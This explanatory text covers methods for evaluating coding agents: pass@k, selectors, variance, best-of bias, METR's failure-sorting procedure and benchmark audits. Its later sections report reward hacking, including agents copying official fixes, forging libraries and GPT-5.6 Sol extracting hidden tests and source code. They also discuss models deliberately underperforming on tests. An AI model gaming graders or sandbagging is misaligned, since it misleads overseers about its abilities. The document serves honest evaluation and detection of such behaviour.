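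Newer models do better on the first attempt and still gain from repeated attempts. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a trained agent solved 43.0% of 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt and 60.7% in at least one of eight attempts. Pooling different systems can also increase the number of tasks solved. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single system solved 396 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while 443 were solved by at least one system in the pool.

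The best settings for one attempt may not be the best for many. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

### Picking the right attempt

A developer applies one patch to the project, so 250 patches are useful only if something can pick out a correct one. Pass@k measures success with a perfect selector, which on a benchmark means the hidden tests. When Chen and colleagues had their best model write 100 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they picked the solution with the highest average probability per token for each problem, it was correct for 44.5% of them, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt.

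Repository repair allows better selectors because agents can write and run tests. In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), an open-weight model made eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Each attempt produced a patch and some tests, and the selector ran the tests from every attempt on the patches from the others. The next table compares the results with those of *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, whose agent also chose among eight attempts.

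| Agent | At least one correct | Selected patch correct | Share of solvable tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' model, 100 attempts | 77.5% | 44.5% | 57% |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, before training | 46.7% | 33.5% | 72% |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, after training | 60.7% | 50.5% | 83% |
| *Kozuchi Agent* | 81.6% | 74.8% | 92% |

The last column can make a selector look better than it is, because on an easy task all eight patches may be correct and any choice is right. In the *Kozuchi Agent* developers' own grading, their selector solved 376 tasks, only 14 more than a simple rule that ordered the patches by size and took the first. That rule left 46 solvable tasks unsolved, so the selector recovered a net 30% of them.

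An imperfect selector limits the value of more attempts. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time, and a test written by an agent accepts 90% of correct patches but also 30% of wrong ones. The selector submits a random patch from those the test accepts, or from all the patches if the test accepts none. Of 100 patches, 30 are correct and 70 are wrong, and the test accepts 27 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. An accepted patch is therefore correct in 27 of 48 cases, or 56%.

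| Attempts | Perfect selector | Imperfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 54% |
| 10 | 97% | 56% |
| 100 | 100% | 56% |

Making more than five attempts hardly helps, because the extra attempts don't make correct patches easier to tell from wrong ones. Only a better test would raise the limit on performance. If the test accepted only 5% of wrong patches, an accepted patch would be correct 89% of the time.

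Brown and colleagues saw a similar ceiling on mathematics problems that have no automatic check. As they went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the score of the best method for selecting an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting, for example, can't select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

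Another approach, used in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, is to merge edits that recur across the candidate patches. This can create a correct patch that none of the attempts produced. The method solved 426 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 38 more than choosing a patch at random.

Evaluators can save compute when comparing patch selectors by generating the patches once and reusing them. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches per task and every selector chose from the same eight, so the scores differed only because of the selection. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also reports the results of a random choice and of a perfect one, which show how much a selector could improve on random choice.

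An estimate of frontier performance should normally use the score of the selected patch and include the cost of every attempt and of the selector. Pass@k is appropriate where the user can check a result easily and reliably, as with a formal proof. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on what choosing among $k$ attempts could achieve.

### Many cheap attempts or one expensive attempt

On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues compared five attempts per task by the cheap DeepSeek model with one attempt per task by each of two more expensive models, all in the same harness.

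| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek scores highest at less than a third of the price, but only because the hidden tests are used to choose among its five attempts. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the untrained agent's selector found a correct patch for 72% of the solvable tasks. With a selector that accurate, DeepSeek would score 21% and come last. To match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would need a selector that found a correct patch for 90% of the solvable tasks.

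In the Kotlin test, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.84 per task and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.02, so one attempt by Opus costs as much as about 40 by Luna. Whether the extra attempts can make up for the weaker model depends on the difficulty of the tasks and on the selector that chooses among the attempts.

In this invented example, a cheap model costs $0.08 per attempt and an expensive one $0.80, so ten cheap attempts cost the same as one expensive attempt. The selector is the imperfect one from the previous example, and its cost is left out.

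| Tasks | Cheap, 1 attempt | Cheap, 10 attempts, perfect selector | Cheap, 10 attempts, imperfect selector | Expensive, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 30 medium | 30% | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| 20 hard | 1% | 10% | 3% | 30% |
| All 100 | 54% | 81% | 66% | 80% |

With a perfect selector, the cheap model matches the expensive one at the same cost, but with the imperfect selector it trails by 14 points. On the hard tasks, the expensive model does better even when the cheap model has a perfect selector, because ten attempts that each have a 1% chance of success rarely include a correct one. Repeated attempts with a cheap model are therefore most useful on tasks of medium difficulty that are easy to check.

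Comparing one model's pass@10 with another's single attempt is unfair, even at equal cost, because only the first model benefits from the hidden tests. In a fair comparison, both models have the same total budget and a selector that doesn't use the hidden tests, and the more expensive model can also make several attempts if the budget allows.

### How much identical runs differ

Repeated attempts also show how much a score varies by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, making 12 configurations. They ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

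Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the same tokens every time, but small numerical differences in the software and hardware can still change a token. In one Django task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, after which one searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. The first run put its new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

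If the attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Tasks that a model always solves or always fails add nothing to the variation in its score between runs. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, the standard deviation would be 2.2 percentage points, so the smaller measured values fit the finding that success rates differ widely between tasks. Scores should vary less for a strong model on an easy benchmark, and can vary much more on a smaller or harder one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises developers to measure the spread in their own tests before treating a small difference as an improvement.

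The number of runs needed to detect a true difference of $\delta$ points between two configurations, at the 5% threshold and with an 80% chance of success, is about

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

for each configuration. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per configuration and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. At $0.84 per task, 9 runs of two configurations on 500 tasks would cost about $7,600.

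### The bias of reporting the best result

The size of the luck in the highest of several scores, which the first section described, depends on how much identical runs differ. Suppose ten configurations are equally good, each with a true score of 60% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

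$$1.54\times 1.5\approx 2.3\text{ points}.$$

The report would therefore give about 62.3% for a configuration that solves 60%. The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations.

| Equally good configurations tried | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |

The best score from several full runs is different from pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts solves it. In six SWE-agent runs with GPT-4, the average score was 17.9%, the best run scored 18.7% and pass@6 was 32.7%. The best run's lead over the average is mostly luck, while pass@6 is the score the agent could reach with six attempts per task and a selector that always picked a correct attempt when there was one.

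Choosing the configuration on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as METR does, removes the bias. In the example, the chosen configuration's expected score on the second set is 60%, because its luck on the first doesn't carry over. If one configuration really is better, it is more likely to score highest on the first set, and its score on the second is still unbiased.

Rerunning the winning configuration on the same tasks is a weaker remedy. It removes the luck of a single run, but the configuration may still suit those tasks better than similar ones.

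Splitting the tasks makes scores noisier because each set is smaller. Splitting 500 tasks in half raises the standard deviation between runs from 1.5 to about 2.1 points on each half. Averaging two runs on each half brings it back to 1.5. Scores on the second set stay unbiased only as long as the evaluator doesn't use them to choose. An evaluator who sees a disappointing score there and tries the runner-up instead has begun to select on the second set too.

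## Runs that are scored wrongly

Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of luck but does not correct a scoring error that recurs in every run, such as a test that rejects a correct repair. An evaluator therefore has to look for false failures, which make a model seem weaker than it is, and false successes, which make it seem stronger. Cognition calls these errors false negatives and false positives when the tests cause them.

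### METR's procedure for false failures

In 2024, METR published guidelines for testing whether a model could do dangerous things on its own. A score that is too low is the worse mistake in such a test, so most of the procedure deals with false failures, which METR calls spurious failures. The aim is a score that shows what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its set-up, without the evaluator having to do all that work first. The procedure has six steps:

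1. Start with a good set-up. Train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best available harness, and if there are several versions, use the one that scores highest.
2. Run it on a set of development tasks and read the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did.
3. Sort the failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs.
4. Fix every spurious failure, and make a serious attempt to improve the rest. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no major type of failure remains, or until the five most important types have had attention and new ones keep appearing.
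5. Run the result on separate test tasks and read every failure again. Correct the spurious ones and leave the others as failures.
6. Write a report that explains each failed run, so that an outsider can check the sorting, and declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly every task | The harness cuts off part of the task instructions | Correct it |
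| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it |
| Trade-off | An easy fix for one task could do harm on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Correct it, or leave it after a reasonable attempt at a fix on the development tasks |

Bad habits are the hardest failures to classify as spurious or real. METR treats a habit as spurious if the mistake is consistently in the same direction and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it. GPT-5's habit in Codex of finishing with an offer to do more, when there was no user to accept, meets both conditions. An agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will need has a real weakness, because no single instruction would fix it.

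When a test task ends in a spurious failure, METR lets the evaluator fix the fault and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success takes the least work but is the riskiest option. If a run crashed after 20 steps of a task that usually takes 200, the agent might have failed later for another reason. A rerun takes more work but doesn't assume that the agent would have succeeded.

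Some patterns in the scores suggest that the sorting or the tasks are at fault. On a task marked out of ten, six runs that score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 may mean that the task sometimes crashes or that its instructions are ambiguous. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the team's fixes suit only the development tasks. METR also warns that discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total, because a developer who wants a model to look harmless could use it to discard successes.

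The procedure takes a lot of work and depends on judgment. METR's *Resources*, a page that accompanies the guidelines, estimates that it would take a small, experienced team perhaps a month, and acknowledges that sorting failures wrongly can make the result too high or too low. METR labelled the collection version 0.1. When it wrote the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested by experiment whether the three kinds of failure behave as described.

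The correction for spurious failures can be small. Without them, METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon would have risen from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 41 minutes, well within the usual margin of error.

The larger change since 2024 is in how evaluators handle false successes, which the guidelines cover in only a few paragraphs. By 2026, METR's standard method was to count cheating as failure, and Artificial Analysis used an AI judge to check every Terminal-Bench run that passed.

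### Crashes and broken environments

Crashes can be hard to recognise because the program that crashes is often the grader, which runs after the agent has finished. Dan and colleagues found many such faults in SWE-Bench Pro. One testing tool started up to 128 parallel processes on small test files and stopped with a message that no tests had run. On Go tasks, the grader ran the tests for the whole repository instead of the relevant part, and sometimes ran out of memory or time.

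In another case, the grader tested the wrong code. Python keeps a compiled copy of each file and uses it again if the file's size and timestamp haven't changed. Some agents used git to set their changes aside and then restore them, which could leave a compiled copy of the old code that seemed up to date. The grader then loaded that copy, so a correct repair failed.

Evaluators can count a crashed run as a failure, leave it out or repeat it. Liu and Han left out runs lost to equipment faults. In its first Claude Code run, Qwen3.8 27B solved 19 of 45 hard tasks, but two attempts were lost, so its score was 19 of 43, or 44.2%, instead of 42.2%. Leaving out crashed runs makes little difference when crashes are rare and random. If crashes mostly affect tasks that are long or need a lot of memory, leaving them out makes the benchmark easier.

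Repeating a run keeps all the tasks in the evaluation, but a run must be repeated only because of a fault outside the agent. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks and fails 50. If the evaluator repeats all the failures, about 25 succeed and the score rises to about 75%, which is the model's pass@2. In their harness comparison, Dan and colleagues repeated runs that timed out without passing, as well as runs lost to crashes, so part of any gain could come from the extra try.

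Whether a limit causes a false failure depends on the purpose of the test. Liu and Han counted every run that hit a limit, because they were comparing harnesses and a harness's limits are part of it. The 33 failed runs that OpenCode cut off during a long reply were real failures of Qwen3.8 27B in OpenCode. For an estimate of what the model can do, those failures are suspect. METR lists wrongly set token and time limits among the bugs that evaluators should correct.

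### Refusals and substitute models

Some models decline requests on safety grounds, and benchmarks that include security work can trigger this. If the provider's safety system blocks an attempt and ends the run, Artificial Analysis repeats the attempt up to ten times and scores it zero if every repeat is blocked. If the model itself declines and the run ends, Artificial Analysis scores the attempt zero without repeating it. In a fallback, the agent switches to another model, often a weaker one, and the finished attempt counts like any other.

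METR's guidelines, by contrast, count ethical refusals as spurious failures, because they don't show a lack of ability. Both rules are reasonable, since a customer has to live with refusals, while in a study of ability they are missing data. Suppose a model finishes 90 of 100 tasks itself and solves 63 of them. Of the other ten, a weaker model takes over six and solves three, and four are blocked.

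| What the score describes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What a customer gets | (63 + 3) / 100 | 66% |
| What the model itself solved | 63 / 100 | 63% |
| Its success on the tasks it finished | 63 / 90 | 70% |
| The most it could have solved | (63 + 10) / 100 | 73% |

The 70% is a fair estimate of the model's ability only if the ten refused tasks are about as hard as the others, which is doubtful when most of them are security tasks. An evaluator should report 66% as the product's score, along with the share of blocked and substituted attempts, and 63% to 73% as the range for the model. Artificial Analysis publishes refusal rates on its leaderboard and notes that providers can change how their safeguards behave, so the rates apply only to the time of testing.

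Artificial Analysis also uses the blocked rate as an upper limit on the points a model loses to refusals, so a rate of 2% means a loss of at most 2 points. This limit doesn't count fallbacks, where a weaker model takes over an attempt. That happened on 8% of Claude Fable 5's attempts, and the weaker model may have failed tasks that Fable would have solved, which could in principle lower the score by up to 8 more points.

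An outside evaluator can leave the safeguards on and report the range of possible scores, but needs the developer's cooperation to get a single score. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version it called "railfree", presumably one without the usual safeguards.

### When a model holds back

A model that recognises a test may also perform below its ability without refusing anything, either because a developer trained it to or for some other reason. Sorting failures helps little, since a deliberate mistake can look like a real weakness. To check whether an evaluation can overcome this, METR suggests training a model to act less capable unless it receives a password, then running the whole procedure without the password to see whether the score still reaches the model's full level. METR did not firmly require this check, and passing it would show only that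 the procedure can uncover that kind of concealment.

A model that holds back can still give a valid lower bound on its ability, because the tasks it solved show what it can do. The claim that a model cannot do something needs more support, including evidence that it tried. Such claims are hard to defend even when a model isn't holding back. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 models, partly because many of the models' failures still looked fixable when testing ended.

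### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Benchmarks drawn from public projects have their answers online, and agents with internet access can find them. Liu and Han checked their early runs for commands that retrieved the official fix. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched it in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), and in 310 of those they then edited a file. Claude models fetched it in 4 of 445 attempts. Of the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. For their published results, Liu and Han blocked the network instead of relying on the prompt to prevent this.

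Stronger models also copy solutions. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had solved 351 tasks by copying the official solutions from GitHub word for word. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 accounted for almost 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark. Models can also find the fix inside the test environment, in the project's stored history of changes. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from those histories.

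Blocking the network is the most reliable way to stop agents from looking up solutions, but it also takes away the documentation that a programmer would use. Artificial Analysis leaves the internet on for its version of FrontierCode and reviews the runs afterwards. A run that fetches the source pull request scores zero, and an AI judge reviews passing runs with less clear signs of cheating. On Terminal-Bench, agents may install packages and read documentation. They may even search for the solution, as long as they fail to find it and do the work themselves. Leaving the internet on is closer to real working conditions, but the score then depends on how well the judge reads the logs.

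Blocking network access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini produced the fix's new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much remembering them raised their scores. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve.

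METR advises evaluators to drop a task from the score when memorisation has raised the result significantly, but only if they have specific evidence of memorisation. Long passages quoted from a known solution, or a working program written in one go on a task that normally needs debugging, would count. A surprisingly high score would not be enough on its own, since the model may be good at that kind of task.

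### Fooling the grader, and graders that miss faults

An agent can also pass by interfering with the grading. This is usually called reward hacking, a term that also covers copying the answer. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same environment where the agent had worked. The grader first restored the test files, but not the installed programs. Dan and colleagues showed the weakness by getting full marks with a scripted agent that did no repair work and replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

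When Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling could not download a software library on certain tasks, they forged the library or its records so that the code would run. These solutions passed in the agents' own environments. Dan and colleagues then copied only the agent's changes to the project into a fresh environment and ran the tests there, and all of the solutions failed. This method doesn't detect a fake library that is part of the submitted change, so the team also searched the changes for signs of one.

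A faulty solution can pass weak tests even when the agent hasn't cheated. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a cache, but the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. Correct code can also need more work before a project would accept it. METR (2025) estimated that repairs that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average.

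Weak tests are hard to count because a solution they wrongly accept looks like any other success, leaving no failed run to investigate. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so for 4.1%.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How cheating is scored can matter more than any other choice in the evaluation. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its simple ReAct harness. In some tasks the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

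| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The 270-hour estimate counts cheating runs as successes and is far above 16 hours, the limit up to which the tasks give reliable results. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide. The 11.3-hour estimate looks more reasonable, but it counts every cheating run as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

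METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's software abilities did not significantly exceed those of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

Better detection would not fully solve the problem, because evaluators would still have to guess how the model would have done without cheating. They can find out by closing the loophole and rerunning the task. METR also believes that the wording of the prompt and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so the instructions for a rerun should state clearly what the agent may not do.

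### Audits of the tasks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, like the function name in the pylint task described earlier. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, the official change for one sympy task fixed three reported problems. The description covered only one of them but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

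The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). OpenAI chose those 138 because a model kept failing them, so the audit was good at finding false failures but had little chance of finding false successes among the other 362.

In Liu and Han's offline runs, Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 34 of 492 tasks in Claude Code, counting its first run on the hard ones. Even if all eight tasks missing from that set were flawed, at least 74 flawed tasks remained, so the model must have passed at least 40 that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized them in training or inferred what the tests required from conventions in the code. The reviewers may also have been too strict. A score above the level that fair solutions should reach is a reason to investigate rather than evidence of ability.

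In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, withdrew that recommendation. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

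SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Dan and colleagues, October 2026) repaired the benchmark by changing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks (66%), counting each under its main defect.

| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grader or environment | Correct solutions fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something unstated | Correct solutions fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct solutions fail | 10 | 5 |
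| Instructions give away the solution | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | Wrong solutions pass | 1 | 33 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

For 223 of the tasks in the 66%, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests, so the 66% isn't the share of tasks that were unsolvable. Without the 228 repairs in the first row, 252 tasks remain, or 34%, which is close to OpenAI's result.

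The team's 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the instructions left out, they added the behaviour to the instructions, but not the way to program it, and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix, then wrote a solution from the new text, and the team kept the edit only if that solution passed. In one task, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. Two agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No configuration had solved the original version, but all five systems solved the task after the engineers added a few words about removing ".app".

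The new scores are much higher.

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

These scores can't be compared directly with the 80.3%, since the models, the tasks and the rules all changed. Repairs turned false failures into successes, including 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 that were corrected by a single fix to the grader. But blocking the network removed false successes. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were closed, and only 15 failures became passes.

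The repairs may also favour the models that helped to find the faults. Part of the audit examined the failed runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it could lead to repairing or removing tasks these models had failed, but not tasks they had wrongly passed. Another part compared the instructions and tests of all 731 tasks without using any runs, which limits the problem. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that all the projects are public and older than the models, so some of the 99.4% could still come from memory.

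### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks and passes 60. A reviewer reads all the transcripts and finds 8 false successes and 6 false failures in which a faulty test rejected a correct repair. The corrected number of successes is

$$60-8+6=58.$$

A strict lower estimate removes the false successes and gives no credit for the false failures, which leaves 52%. An upper estimate counts the false failures as successes and assumes that the agent could have solved the eight falsely passed tasks properly, which gives 66%. The report should give 58% as the score and 52% to 66% as the range.

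| Reading | False successes | False failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Count as failures | Count as failures | 52% |
| Corrected | Count as failures | Count as successes | 58% |
| Upper | Count as successes | Count as successes | 66% |

The corrected score is only two points below the original, although 14 of the 100 marks were wrong, because the errors nearly cancelled out. They may not cancel out for another model that cheats more or runs into different faulty tests. Leaving out the eight false successes would give 58 of 92, or 63%, but if the agent cheated mostly on hard tasks, the remaining 92 tasks are easier than the full set.

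If the six false failures were crashes rather than correct repairs, the evaluator couldn't count them all as successes. The agent properly solved 52 of the other 94 tasks (55%), so about three of the six would probably succeed in a rerun, which would make the corrected score about 55%.

Reading every transcript becomes expensive with thousands of runs, but a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures can be enough. If $S$ is the measured score, $a$ the share of sampled passes that are false and $b$ the share of sampled failures that are false, the corrected score is

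$$S'=S(1-a)+(1-S)\,b.$$

In the example, $a$ is 8/60 and $b$ is 6/40, which again gives 58%. By the same formula, a model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points from corrected failures, but it loses 0.95 points for every 1% of its passes that are false successes. Reviewers who check only a strong model's failed runs therefore miss the larger part of the possible error.

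## Comparing models with human programmers on equal terms

A programmer's results depend on working conditions, just as a model's depend on its set-up. Someone who knows a project, has a week and gets comments from a reviewer will write better code than the same person with ten minutes and a one-line request. If a study compares human code written under the first conditions with model code written under the second, part of the gap comes from the conditions. The study can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether AI writes better or worse code than people, even if all its measurements are accurate.

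### A comparison with almost nothing matched

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares about 507,000 Python and Java functions from popular GitHub projects with versions written by three AI models. Each model wrote its own version of a function from the docstring, a short description of what the function does, and in most cases the function's first line. The Semgrep scanner then searched the human and AI versions for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as passing unchecked text to the operating system. The table gives the share of functions with at least one such pattern.

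| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Cotroneo and colleagues concluded that AI-generated code contains more high-risk vulnerabilities than human-written code. That may be right for the models they tested, but the ChatGPT code dated from April 2023, more than two years before the paper, and the other two models were compressed open-weight models. The models and the human programmers also worked under very different conditions.

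| | Available to the human authors | Available to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The whole project and its discussions | The docstring, usually with the function's first line |
| Tools | Editor, compiler, the project's tests | None |
| Time | No fixed limit, and later revisions | One reply |
| Feedback | Test results, review comments, users' bug reports | None |

The human functions were also a selected sample, because finished projects don't include drafts that reviewers rejected, whereas the study counted each model's first draft.

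The same data can make a model look better than people. The Python checker Pylint gave 1.50 warnings per human function and 0.65 per ChatGPT function, but the human functions were longer, averaging 12.7 lines against 6.9. Nearly half of the human warnings came from a single rule against using another class's internal parts. Developers often do this on purpose, while a model that has never seen the project has few chances to do it.

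| Pylint warnings, Python | Human | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Per function | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Per 100 lines | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Per 100 lines, without that rule | 6.3 | 9.1 |

The last two rows are rough because they use average lengths, but they reverse the order of the two authors. Adjusting for length makes the models look worse on security findings. ChatGPT's Python code had about 2.0 findings per 100 lines, compared with 0.7 for the human code, so the models' shorter functions do not explain their higher rate.

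Cotroneo and colleagues did not check whether the functions worked. An empty function contains no vulnerabilities, and DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,071 of the Java tasks.

### Which people and which model

Even when humans and models get the same context, tools, time and feedback, an evaluator still has to choose which programmers and which model to compare. Human programmers differ at least as much as model tiers do. The human group could be ordinary developers, skilled people new to the project, or its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

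Measuring frontier performance requires comparing the strongest agent with experienced contributors, while measuring typical output requires comparing the mix of models in ordinary use with ordinary developers. Comparing a small model with the developers of popular projects measures neither, although the result can still matter to someone choosing between those two options. Researchers can easily create this mismatch by accident, because published studies tend to test models well behind the best available, as Gringras and Salahshoor found.

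In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with a model, and argued that the methods were often too weak or too poorly documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. A coding study should therefore describe the programmers as precisely as the model, including their experience, pay, familiarity with the project and whether they used AI tools.

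### Security findings with newer models

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, extended the earlier study to C. The human C code had more high-severity findings (13,565) than code from any of the three models (5,941 to 11,491), mostly because of unsafe memory handling. They also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 200 tasks in each language.

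| | Any security finding: human | Opus 4.8 | High-severity finding: human | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Opus 4.8 had about as many general defects as the human programmers (933 findings against 947), and its functions were nearly as long as theirs in Python and Java. The gap in Python security findings remained, and it was statistically significant both overall and for high-severity findings. The Java difference could be due to chance, and the C difference in all findings was of borderline statistical significance.

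The task selection favoured the human programmers. Improta and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least two of the older models had produced several findings of a shared type, and did not require the same of the human code. If a newer model has inherited some of the older models' tendencies, this selection will overstate its rate of findings compared with people's. Opus 4.8 also had only one prompt, with no repository or tests.

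Giving the model a repository would match the context better, but it might not make the code safer. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in each project was secure in one version and less secure in the other, for example because a bounds check was missing. They then attacked the new code with a working exploit, which gives stronger evidence than a scanner's warning.

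Secure solutions were 35.4% less common on average when the similar code was insecure. Every agent was affected, including those running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The experiment had only 20 pairs of tasks, though. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones, and insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4%. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so a review step might prevent many of these mistakes. Human contributors copy existing code too, but the experiments had no human group, so they can't show whether people copy its flaws less often than agents do.

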